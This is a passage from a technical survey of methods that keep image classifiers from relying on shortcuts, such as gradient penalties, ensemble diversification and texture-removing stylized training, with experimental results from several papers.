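The gradient penalty made the classifier much worse. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalizing gradients doesn't help with features of this kind, but the comparison was uneven. Memory limits forced them to train the penalized network in batches of 16 with a low learning rate, and they couldn't search widely for better settings.

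The AUC is also a poor measure of this shortcut. Leaving out every patched image removes the shortcut, yet it raised the AUC by only 0.01. The AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks images. A classifier that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer raises its scores for all patch-free images by similar amounts, which hardly changes their ranking. The shortcut causes errors when the classifier has to decide at a fixed threshold. In Heo and colleagues' experiments on the same photographs, a classifier with default training correctly classified 96.5% of benign lesions when a patch was present and 55.9% when it was absent. Part of that gap may arise because the patched photographs show lesions at a smaller scale and may be easier to classify.

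### Flat at the data, steep in between

As with the shortcut that took only the values −4 and +4, a network could follow the squares in Decoy-MNIST without incurring a gradient penalty. The squares have ten training shades: 30, 55, 80 and so on up to 255. Suppose a network's output depends on the shade $s$ through

$$g(s) = s - \frac{25}{2\pi}\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{25}\right), \qquad g'(s) = 1-\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{25}\right).$$

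At each of the ten shades, the sine is zero, so $g(s)$ equals $s$ and reveals the digit. The cosine is 1, so the slope and the penalty are both zero. Halfway between two shades, the slope rises to 2, so the graph looks like a staircase with every training example on a flat step.

The difference in output between two shades is the total slope between them:

$$g(b) - g(a) = \int_a^b g'(s)\,ds.$$

The slopes at $a$ and $b$ don't constrain this integral unless the function is smooth enough for the slope to stay similar between those points.

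Heo and colleagues observed a milder version of this in a small network with two inputs, one of them irrelevant. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant input near any training point, but it curved with that input elsewhere. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. They also proved, for a family of random smooth functions, that forcing the slope along that input to zero at the training points still leaves the output dependent on it, and that this dependence shrinks only as the functions become smoother overall. However, weight decay smooths the response to every input, including the useful ones.

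### Training on altered patches

If a region shouldn't matter, one can alter it during training and require the same answer. Heo and colleagues minimize

$$\sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_d| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n),\, y_n\big)\Big],$$

where the mask $m_n$ is 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, so the change $\epsilon$ affects only those pixels, each by at most $\kappa$. The staircase function does badly under this objective once $\kappa$ is large enough to move a square from one training shade to the next.

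Finding the worst change exactly is impractical, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The simplest averages the loss over random noise in the masked region. The second uses gradient ascent to search for a harmful change. The third, *interval bound propagation*, calculates a guaranteed range for every unit's output, layer by layer, and trains the network on the worst outputs in the final range. They recommend this third method only for networks of fewer than four layers, because it scales poorly.

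All three have trouble with large masked regions. A linear example shows why this happens with random noise. Suppose $D$ irrelevant inputs each equal the target exactly, while one relevant input equals the target plus an error of variance $1/K$. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to every irrelevant input, the best predictor gives the relevant input a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K = 10$, that weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant input but 0.01 for a thousand. Averaging the thousand noisy copies cancels most of the noise, so the predictor can still use the shortcut.

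This probably explains the results on the version of Decoy-MNIST in which half the image is decoy. Gradient ascent reached 67.6% accuracy and interval bounds 68.1%, slightly below the gradient penalty's 72.5%. Adding the gradient penalty to either one raised accuracy to 96.9%. The networks' gradients suggest that the gradient penalty and interval bounds have complementary faults. The gradient penalty reduced sensitivity to the decoy almost to zero, but it also flattened the response to the digit, so the decoy's gradient was still 0.26 times the digit's. With interval bounds, that ratio was only 0.05, but the decoy's gradient was much larger than with the gradient penalty.

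On the skin photographs, Heo and colleagues report accuracy for each group. The last column below averages the two groups without patches.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Random noise | 62.3% | 97.8% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
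| Gradient ascent | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Interval bounds | 68.4% | 98.5% | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| Gradient ascent and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

Every method did better on patch-free benign lesions but missed more cancers. The gradient penalty gained 11 points on those benign lesions and lost 16 on cancers. Raising the threshold for calling a lesion malignant would have had much the same effect without retraining. Only the combined method gained more than a point on average.

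### Bounding the gradient over a neighbourhood

Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the largest gradient anywhere near the training point:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert \le \epsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\rVert .$$

The maximum covers every change of up to $\epsilon$ to the masked pixels, so it accounts for the steep parts of the staircase. If the gradient stays below $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, the output can change by at most about $\delta\epsilon$.

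This maximum is also impractical to compute exactly. Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by taking the worst of several random samples, by gradient ascent, or by interval bounds. They carry the interval bounds through the forward and backward passes to get a guaranteed range for the gradient. Their formulas measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood, but the objective limits the gradient's size. A network that used the patch linearly would have the same gradient everywhere and would not be penalized by these formulas, so an implementation has to penalize the size as well.

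The interval version did best on Decoy-MNIST, with 97.0% accuracy overall and 94.7% on the worst digit. The ordinary gradient penalty scored 92.2% and 85.4%, and Heo's interval training combined with that penalty scored 93.1% and 88.1%. On the skin photographs, random sampling did best, although it is the crudest of the three approximations. It raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 78.2%, while the ordinary penalty reached 63.0%. Average accuracy over the groups also rose, from 82.0% to 87.3%, so the gain does not seem to come only from a change of threshold.

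The method also works on text. Ghitu and colleagues put the word "spielberg" before every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" before every negative one, then inserted one of the two at random in each test review. The language model BERT scored 50.0% with default training, 71.4% with an ordinary penalty on the gradients of the marked words, and 86.8% with the gradient-ascent version of the new objective. They didn't run the interval version on BERT.

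Ghitu and colleagues also tested what happens on Decoy-MNIST when some of the masks are removed or damaged. As the share of masked images fell, the interval version kept its worst-group accuracy until no masks were left. Enlarged masks did the most harm because they also covered useful pixels. Shrunken masks did little harm, which is surprising because any uncovered part of the square still shows its shade. They recommend a few accurate masks over many poor ones, and warn that when an image contains several shortcuts, suppressing one can make the network rely more on another.

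### Penalizing sensitivity in a learned code

Masks are hard to draw when a shortcut has no fixed place in the image, as with gender in a photograph of a face. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) applies the penalty to a learned code instead of to pixels. The code comes from a *variational autoencoder*, in which an encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers $z$ and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. An extra term in the loss encourages the numbers to vary independently. Ideally, the code is *disentangled*, meaning that each number controls one property of the image, such as colour.

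For each number $z_j$, they compute the strength of its correlation with the label, $v_j = |\mathrm{corr}(z_j, y)|$, using the encoder's average value for each image. They then add noise in proportion to this correlation,

$$\bar z_j = z_j + \alpha v_j e_j, \qquad e_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

and train the classifier to predict the label from $\bar z$ while keeping its outputs on $z$ and $\bar z$ close. For small noise, the expected squared difference between the two outputs is approximately

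$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f(\bar z) - f(z)\big\rVert^2 \approx \alpha^2 \sum_j v_j^2 \left\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right\rVert^2 .$$

This is a gradient penalty that uses the correlations instead of a hand-drawn mask. With noise of a realistic size, it also compares outputs at separate points, which makes a staircase in the output easier to detect.

The method needs no counterexamples because it assumes that a shortcut occupies its own numbers in the code and that those numbers correlate with the label more strongly than the intended features do. This held on coloured MNIST digits, where one number had a correlation of about 0.72 with the label, and varying it changed the colour while mostly preserving the shape. When Pal and colleagues weakened the term that encourages the numbers to be independent, the correlation spread over many numbers, and accuracy with the colours reversed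 fell to about 10%, the same as with default training.

The stars and moons show how the assumption could fail even with a perfectly disentangled code. Stars were in the top right or bottom left, so neither the horizontal nor the vertical position correlated with the label by itself. If the code stored the two coordinates separately, the method would add no noise to them and would penalize size or shape instead.

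Where the assumption holds, the results are good. Pal and colleagues made the colour of each training digit always match its label, with a quarter of the labels flipped so that shape could predict at most about 75% of them. With the colours reversed, default training and two methods that give more weight to suspected counterexamples all scored 0%, while the new method scored 70.3%. When colour carried no information, the new method scored 68.8% on the ordinary test, against 74.4% for default training, so using it on data without a shortcut lowered the score by almost six points.

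Pal and colleagues also tested the method on CelebA and Waterbirds after removing all the counterexamples. It raised worst-group accuracy for blond hair in CelebA from 27.5% to 58.9%, but on Waterbirds only from 23.9% to 31.0%, which is still worse than guessing. They attribute the small gain on Waterbirds to the backgrounds being too complex and spread out for the code to isolate. A version that worked on the features of a pretrained classifier reached 87.3% on Waterbirds, but its training set included counterexamples, and they selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

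### What an input gradient shows

The staircase has a zero gradient on a feature that it uses. The opposite error also occurs. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found large gradients on parts of an image that a network ignored. (All three had also worked on the slab experiments.)

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One holds a handwritten zero or one, which determines the label, and the other holds a fixed square pattern that carries no information about the label. Networks reached 99.99% test accuracy, and blanking the uninformative block left their predictions unchanged on almost every image. Yet the input gradients were large on both blocks. When the digit was always on top, the gradients were large only on the digit.

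Shah and colleagues call this *feature leakage*, meaning that the gradient on one image also highlights places where other images have their useful features. They proved that it occurs in a very wide network with one hidden layer, where the largest-margin solution can have equally large gradients on every block that ever contains the signal. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. Drawing part of a digit in the uninformative block would change the output, so the gradient there can be large even though nothing in that block influenced the current answer.

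They also tested natural images. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, made one dataset that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another that kept only the bottom-ranked ones, and trained a new network on each. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should do better. It did on photographs of house numbers. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the ranking was no better than a random one. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels were more useful than the top-ranked ones whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. This method measures which pixels carry information about the label, but the original network may have used different ones, so BlockMNIST is the more direct test. With adversarially trained networks, large gradients did mark the useful pixels, both on BlockMNIST and on all four natural datasets.

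In the colour task, the corners and top row were in the same place in every image, so leakage is less of a concern for the gradient evidence. The position of the patches in the skin photographs varies, so a heat map of gradients would be weaker evidence there.

### The 2026 comparison

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared several of these objectives on one dataset and measured the networks' behaviour separately from their gradients. They pasted clothing items from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs and asked networks to identify the item. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper left corner, the type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. It matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. The ordinary test used the same percentage as training, and the shifted test assigned the shortcut at random, so it matched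 the label 10% of the time. The main results are for ResNet18, trained from random weights on 20,000 images.

They tested four additions to the cross-entropy loss, all based on a mask of the item:

- *Sufficiency* also trains the network to classify the item on a plain background.
- *Uncertainty* covers the item and penalizes confident answers.
- *Invariance* penalizes the share of the input gradient that lies outside the item.
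- *Alignment* rewards a gradient map that matches the item's outline.

With default training, a stronger shortcut raised accuracy on the ordinary test and lowered it on the shifted test, most of all for the square and the tint. Sufficiency improved accuracy on the shifted test most. The objectives that alter the training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for Invariance and Alignment. Sufficiency's clearest gains came with the square and with backgrounds that strongly matched the label. It was less effective against the tint, because the colour also covers the item and remains when the item is cut out. The Uncertainty objective rarely helped. When the shortcut was weak or absent, there was little to gain.

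Several of these gains came with lower accuracy on the ordinary test, especially when the shortcut was strong. Some loss is expected, since using the shortcut raises accuracy on that test. The benefits of the four objectives didn't add up when all four were combined. The combination helped in some settings with the square, but often caused comparatively large losses on the ordinary test. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each objective's strength by its accuracy on the shifted test, so all the reported gains are somewhat optimistic, and the 1.6 points may be partly luck. A pretrained vision transformer showed the same overall pattern, with less room for improvement.

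The researchers tested the networks on the item alone and on the shortcut alone to see which evidence they used. Sufficiency moved networks towards the item most reliably. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less consistent effects on behaviour, but they changed the explanations most, raising the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 points on average. This increase was clearer for gradient-based explanation methods than for methods such as LIME, which alter the image and measure how the output changes. This is probably because both objectives use a normalized gradient map, so a network can improve its score by increasing the gradient on the item without changing its response to the shortcut.

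Sufficiency also fails to rule out the shortcut. The original images, which contain the square, remain in the training set, so a network can use the square when it is present and the item when the square is absent. Randomizing the square, as Teso and Kersting did with irrelevant features, would make that rule fail in training.

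## Training a set of models to rely on different parts of an image

Most of the gradient penalties for images need a mask, so someone has to know where the shortcut is. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tried to do without this knowledge. They trained many models at once and penalized them for being sensitive to the same parts of the input, hoping that at least one would follow the intended rule. Someone then has to pick out that model. (Damien Teney also led the later work on learned activation functions.)

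### Four images in one

Teney and colleagues extended Shah's two-part images to collages of four small grey images: a handwritten digit from MNIST, a house number from SVHN, an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class, both numbers are zero, the clothing is a pullover and the photograph shows a car. In the other, both numbers are one, the clothing is a coat and the photograph shows a truck. Each part therefore predicts the label perfectly.

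The training set has 51,200 collages. Four shifted tests each keep one part tied to the label and randomize the other three. A model that uses only the digit should score close to 100% on the test that keeps the digit tied to the label and close to 50% on the others.

The classifier was a small fully connected network with two hidden layers of 16 units. To see how well it could use each part of the collage, the researchers trained it on collages in which only that part was informative. It reached 99.7% accuracy with the digit, 89.7% with the house number, 77.4% with the clothing and 68.7% with the photograph.

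They then trained 32 networks from different random starts on the ordinary collages, and repeated the experiment five times. All the networks used the digit. On each of the other tests, even the best of the 32 scored between 50.0% and 51.2%. Spectral decoupling and two penalties on the size of the input gradient made no difference. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training, raised the best scores to only about 55%.

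### The gradient-alignment penalty

The new objective adds up the models' prediction losses and a penalty for every pair of models:

$$\sum_i R(g_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla_h g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h_k).$$

Here $R(g_i)$ is the prediction loss of model $i$ over the training set, and $h_k$ is the input of example $k$. In the penalty, $g_i(h_k)$ is the score of the class that model $i$ ranks highest. The dot product is large when two models respond to the same inputs in the same direction.

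Two linear models show how this makes the learned rules differ. Suppose each image has only two features, a digit of size 2 and a photograph of size 1. In training, both features have the same sign as the label, so a model with weights $a$ and $b$ gives each example a signed score of $2a + b$. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights in the ratio 2 to 1. When the score reaches 1, both models have the weights $(0.4, 0.2)$ and rely mainly on the digit.

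A linear model's input gradient is its weight vector, so the penalty on the pair is proportional to $w_1\cdot w_2$, which is now 0.2. Adding $t$ to a model's digit weight and subtracting $2t$ from its photograph weight leaves every training score unchanged. If one model moves by $t$ in this direction and the other moves by $t$ in the opposite direction, then

$$w_1\cdot w_2 = 0.2 - 5t^2.$$

The penalty falls as the models separate, and the prediction loss does not resist. At $t = 0.2$, the two gradients are at right angles:

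| Model | Digit weight | Photograph weight | Training score | Score for the digit's class when the parts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the penalty | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Model 1, after | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1 | +1.4 |
| Model 2, after | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 |

Model 2 now follows the photograph. The models need different starting weights because the penalty has no slope at $t = 0$, so two identical models would stay identical. In this linear version, the penalty falls below zero and keeps falling as $t$ grows, so the objective has no minimum and the result depends on when training stops. The squared cosine that Ross and colleagues used for the same purpose cannot fall below zero.

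For linear models, pushing the gradients apart and pushing the weights apart are the same thing. With hidden layers they are not. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, can move a network far away in weight space without changing any of its outputs. A penalty on similar weights could therefore produce 32 copies of the digit rule with their units in different orders. Input gradients are unaffected by such rearrangements. They also determine, to a first approximation, how predictions change away from a training example $h_{\text{tr}}$:

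$$g_i(h) \approx g_i(h_{\text{tr}}) + (h - h_{\text{tr}})\cdot\nabla_h g_i(h_{\text{tr}}).$$

The prediction loss makes the first term nearly the same for all the models, so only the second term can make their answers on new inputs differ.

### What the models learned

With the penalty, the 32 models in each of the five runs included some that used each part of the collage. Teney and colleagues report that more models relied on the digit and the clothing than on the house number and the photograph, but they don't give counts. The table shows the best model on each test.

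| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 32 models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Penalty, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Penalty, 32 models | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Penalty, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Only this part informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Most of these models had specialized. The best model on house numbers scored between 51% and 52% on the other three tests. The best model on photographs scored 56.1% on clothing, so it relied slightly on the clothing too.

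The models had to be trained together. The supplement to *Evading the Simplicity Bias* describes an earlier version that trained them one after another, penalizing each new model for resembling the previous ones. Each new model relied on another pixel of the digit, and none moved to a different part of the collage. Repeated masking also works in sequence, so it may have the same problem. The supplement reports that the researchers who developed that method had come to the same view in private correspondence.

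The gains on ordinary photographs were smaller. In the Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) dataset, the training images show six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test images show the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The models were small classifiers on top of a fixed pretrained network. Without the penalty, 64 models averaged 62.0% accuracy, and the best reached 64.9%. With the penalty, the average was 64.4% and the best reached 67.1%.

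These figures are weak evidence that the models learned different rules. The gap between the best model and the average was 2.9 points without the penalty and 2.7 points with it, so the whole set improved without spreading out. Two methods that don't compare models, spectral decoupling and a penalty on the size of the gradient, both reached 67.0%. Teney and colleagues suggest that the average rose because default training finds the simplest rule, so any different rule is more complex, and more complex rules happen to work better on this dataset. They chose the penalty's strength using the test set, both for their method and for the alternatives.

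PACS contains seven kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Models train on three styles and are tested on the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of test style, the best of 64 models scored 82.9% without the penalty and 84.2% with it. A more convincing result came when the researchers used the models that did best on paintings to detect horses and people in another dataset, VLCS. The AUC was 0.746 for the model trained without the penalty and 0.797 for the one trained with it. The other penalties gave AUCs between 0.735 and 0.763.

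### Different gradients, same answers

Ross and colleagues warned in 2018 that two models can have perpendicular gradients and still give the same answer to every realistic image. In the linear example, adding a third input that is always zero could cause this. If one model gives that input a weight of +0.45 and the other gives it −0.45, the dot product falls from 0.2 to about zero, but both models still rely on the digit.

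Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, found that this happens in practice. They returned to the collages with a slightly different set-up and trained eight models with the gradient-alignment penalty. The best scores were 53.5% on house numbers and 50.5% on photographs, and the gradients showed that each model relied on only one or a few pixels. With 128 models, the best scores rose to 84.9% and 61.5%. In the original experiments, eight models had been enough to reach 82.1% on house numbers, so the number of models needed seems to depend heavily on details of the training.

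Their remedy is to discourage sensitivity to changes that don't occur in real images. They first learn the main ways in which the collages vary, using either principal component analysis or a variational autoencoder. During training, they project each model's input gradient onto those directions and penalize what is left over:

$$\big\lVert \operatorname{proj}(\nabla_x f(x)) - \nabla_x f(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

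An always-zero pixel lies outside these directions, so a model is now penalized for using it. With this term added, eight models reached 85.1% on house numbers and 62.1% on photographs. The researchers then removed both penalties and fine-tuned each model on only the pixels it was more sensitive to than the other seven were. Scores rose to 90.9% and 67.4%, each close to what the network could achieve when only that part of the image was informative.

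The method worked with 4 to 24 models but stopped working with more. This matches a separate estimate that the collages vary in about 24 independent directions, since the number of mutually perpendicular gradients can't exceed the number of independent directions. But the researchers learned those directions from unlabeled images that included the test collages, where the four parts occur in every combination, whereas the training collages never show a zero next to a truck. Training therefore used some information about the shift between the training and test collages.

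### Choosing a model

Every score in the collage table comes from choosing the best model by its test results. Training doesn't indicate which model to keep, because all of them fit the labels. Choosing by accuracy on an ordinary validation set would favour the digit models, which make the fewest mistakes.

Reviewers raised this problem, and Teney and colleagues reply that no training method could avoid it. In BAR, the same images and labels could be used for a task in which the network should recognize places instead of activities. Training therefore requires extra information about which task is intended, and they argue that model selection is a convenient stage at which to provide it. Many other methods need extra information during training, such as a label for the source of every image. Selection can instead use a small labelled set from the new conditions, or an expert who inspects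 which part of the image each model uses.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives theoretical support for the first half of this reply. It studies methods that look for features whose relation to the label is the same in several training environments. If the shortcut behaves the same way in every environment, the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. If its behavior varies, a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

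Teney and colleagues also defend reporting the best model's score because it is the upper limit for any selection method, including future ones. They suspect that researchers who publish a single model have usually checked its test score during development. Their comparison is fair in one respect, because they also report the best of 64 default models. But the upper limit is useful only if a selection method can get near it, which depends on how much information selection needs.

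For the collages, choosing among four perfectly learned rules would take at least two labelled images, because a label with two possible values can at best halve the number of candidate rules. But the learned rules were far from perfect. The best photograph model was right about 61% of the time when only the photograph mattered, and telling it apart from a model that guesses would take roughly 150 randomly chosen images.

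In a more realistic case, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained 12 classifiers to detect tumours in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals. Default training scored 68.4% on the test hospital, and the best of the 12 scored 82.5%. But the models that did best on the validation hospital, which was also absent from training, were usually not the ones that did best on the test hospital. A labelled sample from the test hospital was enough to choose between the models. Their accuracy on 1% of its images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the full test.

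Selecting the best model also assumes that one model has learned the whole intended rule. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that training too few models might leave the intended rule mixed with a shortcut, and training too many might split it among several models. In the second case, even the best model would have learned only part of the rule.

### Removing what the first model used

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, train one model, remove the information it relies on from the inputs, and then train a second. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very wide network with one hidden layer depends only on a single linearly separable feature, no matter how many complex features could also predict the label. The first layer's weights then all point along that feature, so they can be used to identify what to remove.

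*OrthoP* finds the strongest few directions in the first model's input weights, projects them out of every input, and trains a second model on what remains. In the setting of the theorem, the second model provably depends only on the other features.

Morwani and colleagues tested OrthoP on features from a pretrained ResNet-50. On Shah's digit-and-photograph images, the outputs of two independently trained models had a correlation of 0.998 within each class, and OrthoP reduced it to 0.787. On Waterbirds, OrthoP reduced the correlation only from 0.997 to 0.938, so the second model still behaved much like the first. Averaging the two models' outputs made predictions more robust to random noise in the features, but this doesn't show that either model relied on the bird.

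Sequential training may do better here than in Teney's early attempts because the inputs are different. In a raw image, the information about a digit is spread over many pixels, so removing a few leaves plenty of others that carry the same information. A pretrained network may concentrate most of that information in a few directions, which would make it easier to delete.

### Disagreement on unlabeled images

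When unlabeled images from the new conditions are available, one can compare the models' predictions instead of their gradients. Some of these images will pair a zero with a truck, and a model that relies on the digit will label them differently from one that relies on the photograph. Two methods from 2022 train models to match the labels on the training set and to disagree with one another on the unlabeled images.

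The method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), called D-BAT, trains a default model first. It then trains a second model with a loss that is low when the two give opposite answers:

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_i(c)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to class $c$. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that a model and its exact opposite depend on the same features. Their method, DivDis, therefore makes the answers statistically independent by minimizing the mutual information

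$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\big\Vert\,p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\big).$$

The mutual information between two models' answers is zero when knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other. DivDis trains both models at once as two output layers on a shared network.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds after removing every training image whose background contradicted the bird. DivDis scored 82.4% on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble and 33.4% for their implementation of Teney's gradient penalty. The setup gave DivDis an advantage over the gradient penalty because only DivDis used unlabeled images of birds on the wrong background. Each method also used only two models, and the gradient penalty works better with many more.

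DivDis also needs few labels to choose between the two models. It requests labels for the images where the models disagree most, because those are the most informative. The experiments normally used 16 labels, but one was enough for the digit-and-photograph images. A heat map of a single training image could also have been enough to choose, since one model responded to the digit and the other to the photograph.

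*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested these methods on the digit-and-photograph images, varying how often the two parts matched in the unlabeled set. D-BAT did best when they never matched, which makes the photograph rule the exact opposite of the digit rule, and DivDis did best when they matched half the time, which makes the two rules independent. These are the relationships that the two objectives reward. At other proportions of matching images, each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Someone who collects unlabeled images usually doesn't know this proportion, because measuring it requires knowing the shortcut.

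They also proved that disagreement alone guarantees very little. Take two unlabeled images whose correct labels are both 0, and three models that answer (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). No two models agree on more than half the images, yet none gets more than half right. The same can happen with $n$ images and $2n - 1$ models whenever $n$ is a power of two. Training more models didn't help in practice either. On Waterbirds, going from two models to five left D-BAT's best score at 57.1% and DivDis's at about 50%.

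Success therefore depends on which rules the network learns easily. A new model can disagree with the first in many ways, and training has to lead it to one that makes sense. When Benoit and colleagues replaced the best pretrained network for a dataset with the second best, accuracy fell by up to 20 points. In another experiment, they kept the training images fixed and built two unlabeled sets from CIFAR-10. With one set, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18. With the other, it scored 55.4% using the fully connected network and 77.0% using ResNet18.

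Later work loosened some of these requirements. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) presents a version of disagreement training that needs no separate unlabeled set. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several output layers to agree on clean remote-sensing images and disagree on blurred copies. It uses the disagreement to detect unfamiliar images, so nobody has to decide which output layer is right.

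## Removing texture cues so that image classifiers use shape

Designers who know which cue a network should ignore can make that cue useless in the training images. In the colour task, they could delete the corner pixels because the two rules used separate pixels. An object's texture, such as fur or wrinkled skin, covers the same pixels that show its shape, so they can't delete one without the other. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first measured how much networks relied on texture, then replaced it with a random one.

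### A cat with elephant skin

They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. Applied to a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, it produces a cat's outline filled with wrinkled grey skin. The researchers made 1,280 of these *cue-conflict* images in 16 everyday categories. They tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. All four networks had correctly classified every original object and texture image, so a network that misclassified the combined image could still recognize the cat in the original photograph.

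On the plain photograph, ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71.1%. On the version with elephant skin, it gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three predictions was a cat.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked a category, with instructions that favoured neither cue. The researchers summarized the answers as a shape share,

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

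where the two counts are the answers that matched the image's shape and its texture. The share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Answers that matched neither cue don't count, and there were many of them, because a substantial fraction of the images were hard for people and networks alike.

Networks had also done much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. That is weaker evidence, since the networks had never trained on such images and might have failed for that reason. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs, and each one combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, so the network's answer can show which cue it used.

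Image classifiers probably rely on texture rather than shape because texture is more available. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte points out that far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, and that a network's first layers detect local features. For example, a disc with a radius of 80 pixels covers about 20,000 pixels, but its boundary is about 500 pixels long.

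### Repainting the training images

To remove the texture cue, Geirhos and colleagues created *Stylized-ImageNet* by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Each painting's style appears about 16 times in the training set, almost always on images from different classes.

This restricts the input by scrambling the texture cue, which is still visible but no longer predicts the label. Unless the network memorizes individual images, a rule based on style alone can do no better than assign equal probability to all 1,000 classes, which gives a cross-entropy of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ per image. A network that responds to style makes extra errors, so training reduces that response.

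After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50's shape share rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the rise came from the training images. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training images and the cue-conflict test, so the network is unlikely to have learned only to cope with one method's artefacts.

Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on stylized images reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, while a network trained on photographs reached only 16.4% on stylized images. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models that learn to*, found the same asymmetry with faces. Networks fine-tuned only on textureless faces readily generalized to textured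 ones, but networks fine-tuned on face photographs could hardly recognize faces from their geometry alone.

Ignoring texture lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, where texture is often good evidence. The network trained only on stylized images classified 60.2% of photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for default training. When the researchers trained on both datasets and then fine-tuned on photographs, accuracy rose to 76.7%. This small gain doesn't show that shape is the better rule for photographs. Texture is still useful for classifying the photographs in the combined training set, so a network could use texture on photographs and shape on stylized images.

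The other benefits aren't closely related to the shape share either. As the starting point for an object detector, the network trained only on stylized images scored 70.6, about the same as the default network's 70.7, even though its shape share was almost four times as high. The two networks trained on both datasets scored 74.0 and 75.1. But the stylized network was more robust than the default one to almost every distortion, including noise and reduced contrast. Blur was the exception, which Geirhos and colleagues tentatively link to the amount of fine detail in paintings.

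### Networks limited to small patches

The opposite restriction removes overall shape and keeps local detail. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called *BagNets* by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. Each unit in the last convolutional layer then depends on a square patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. The network scores every patch for every class and averages the scores, so it can't use the arrangement of the patches. A picture of five loose wheels would therefore count as stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

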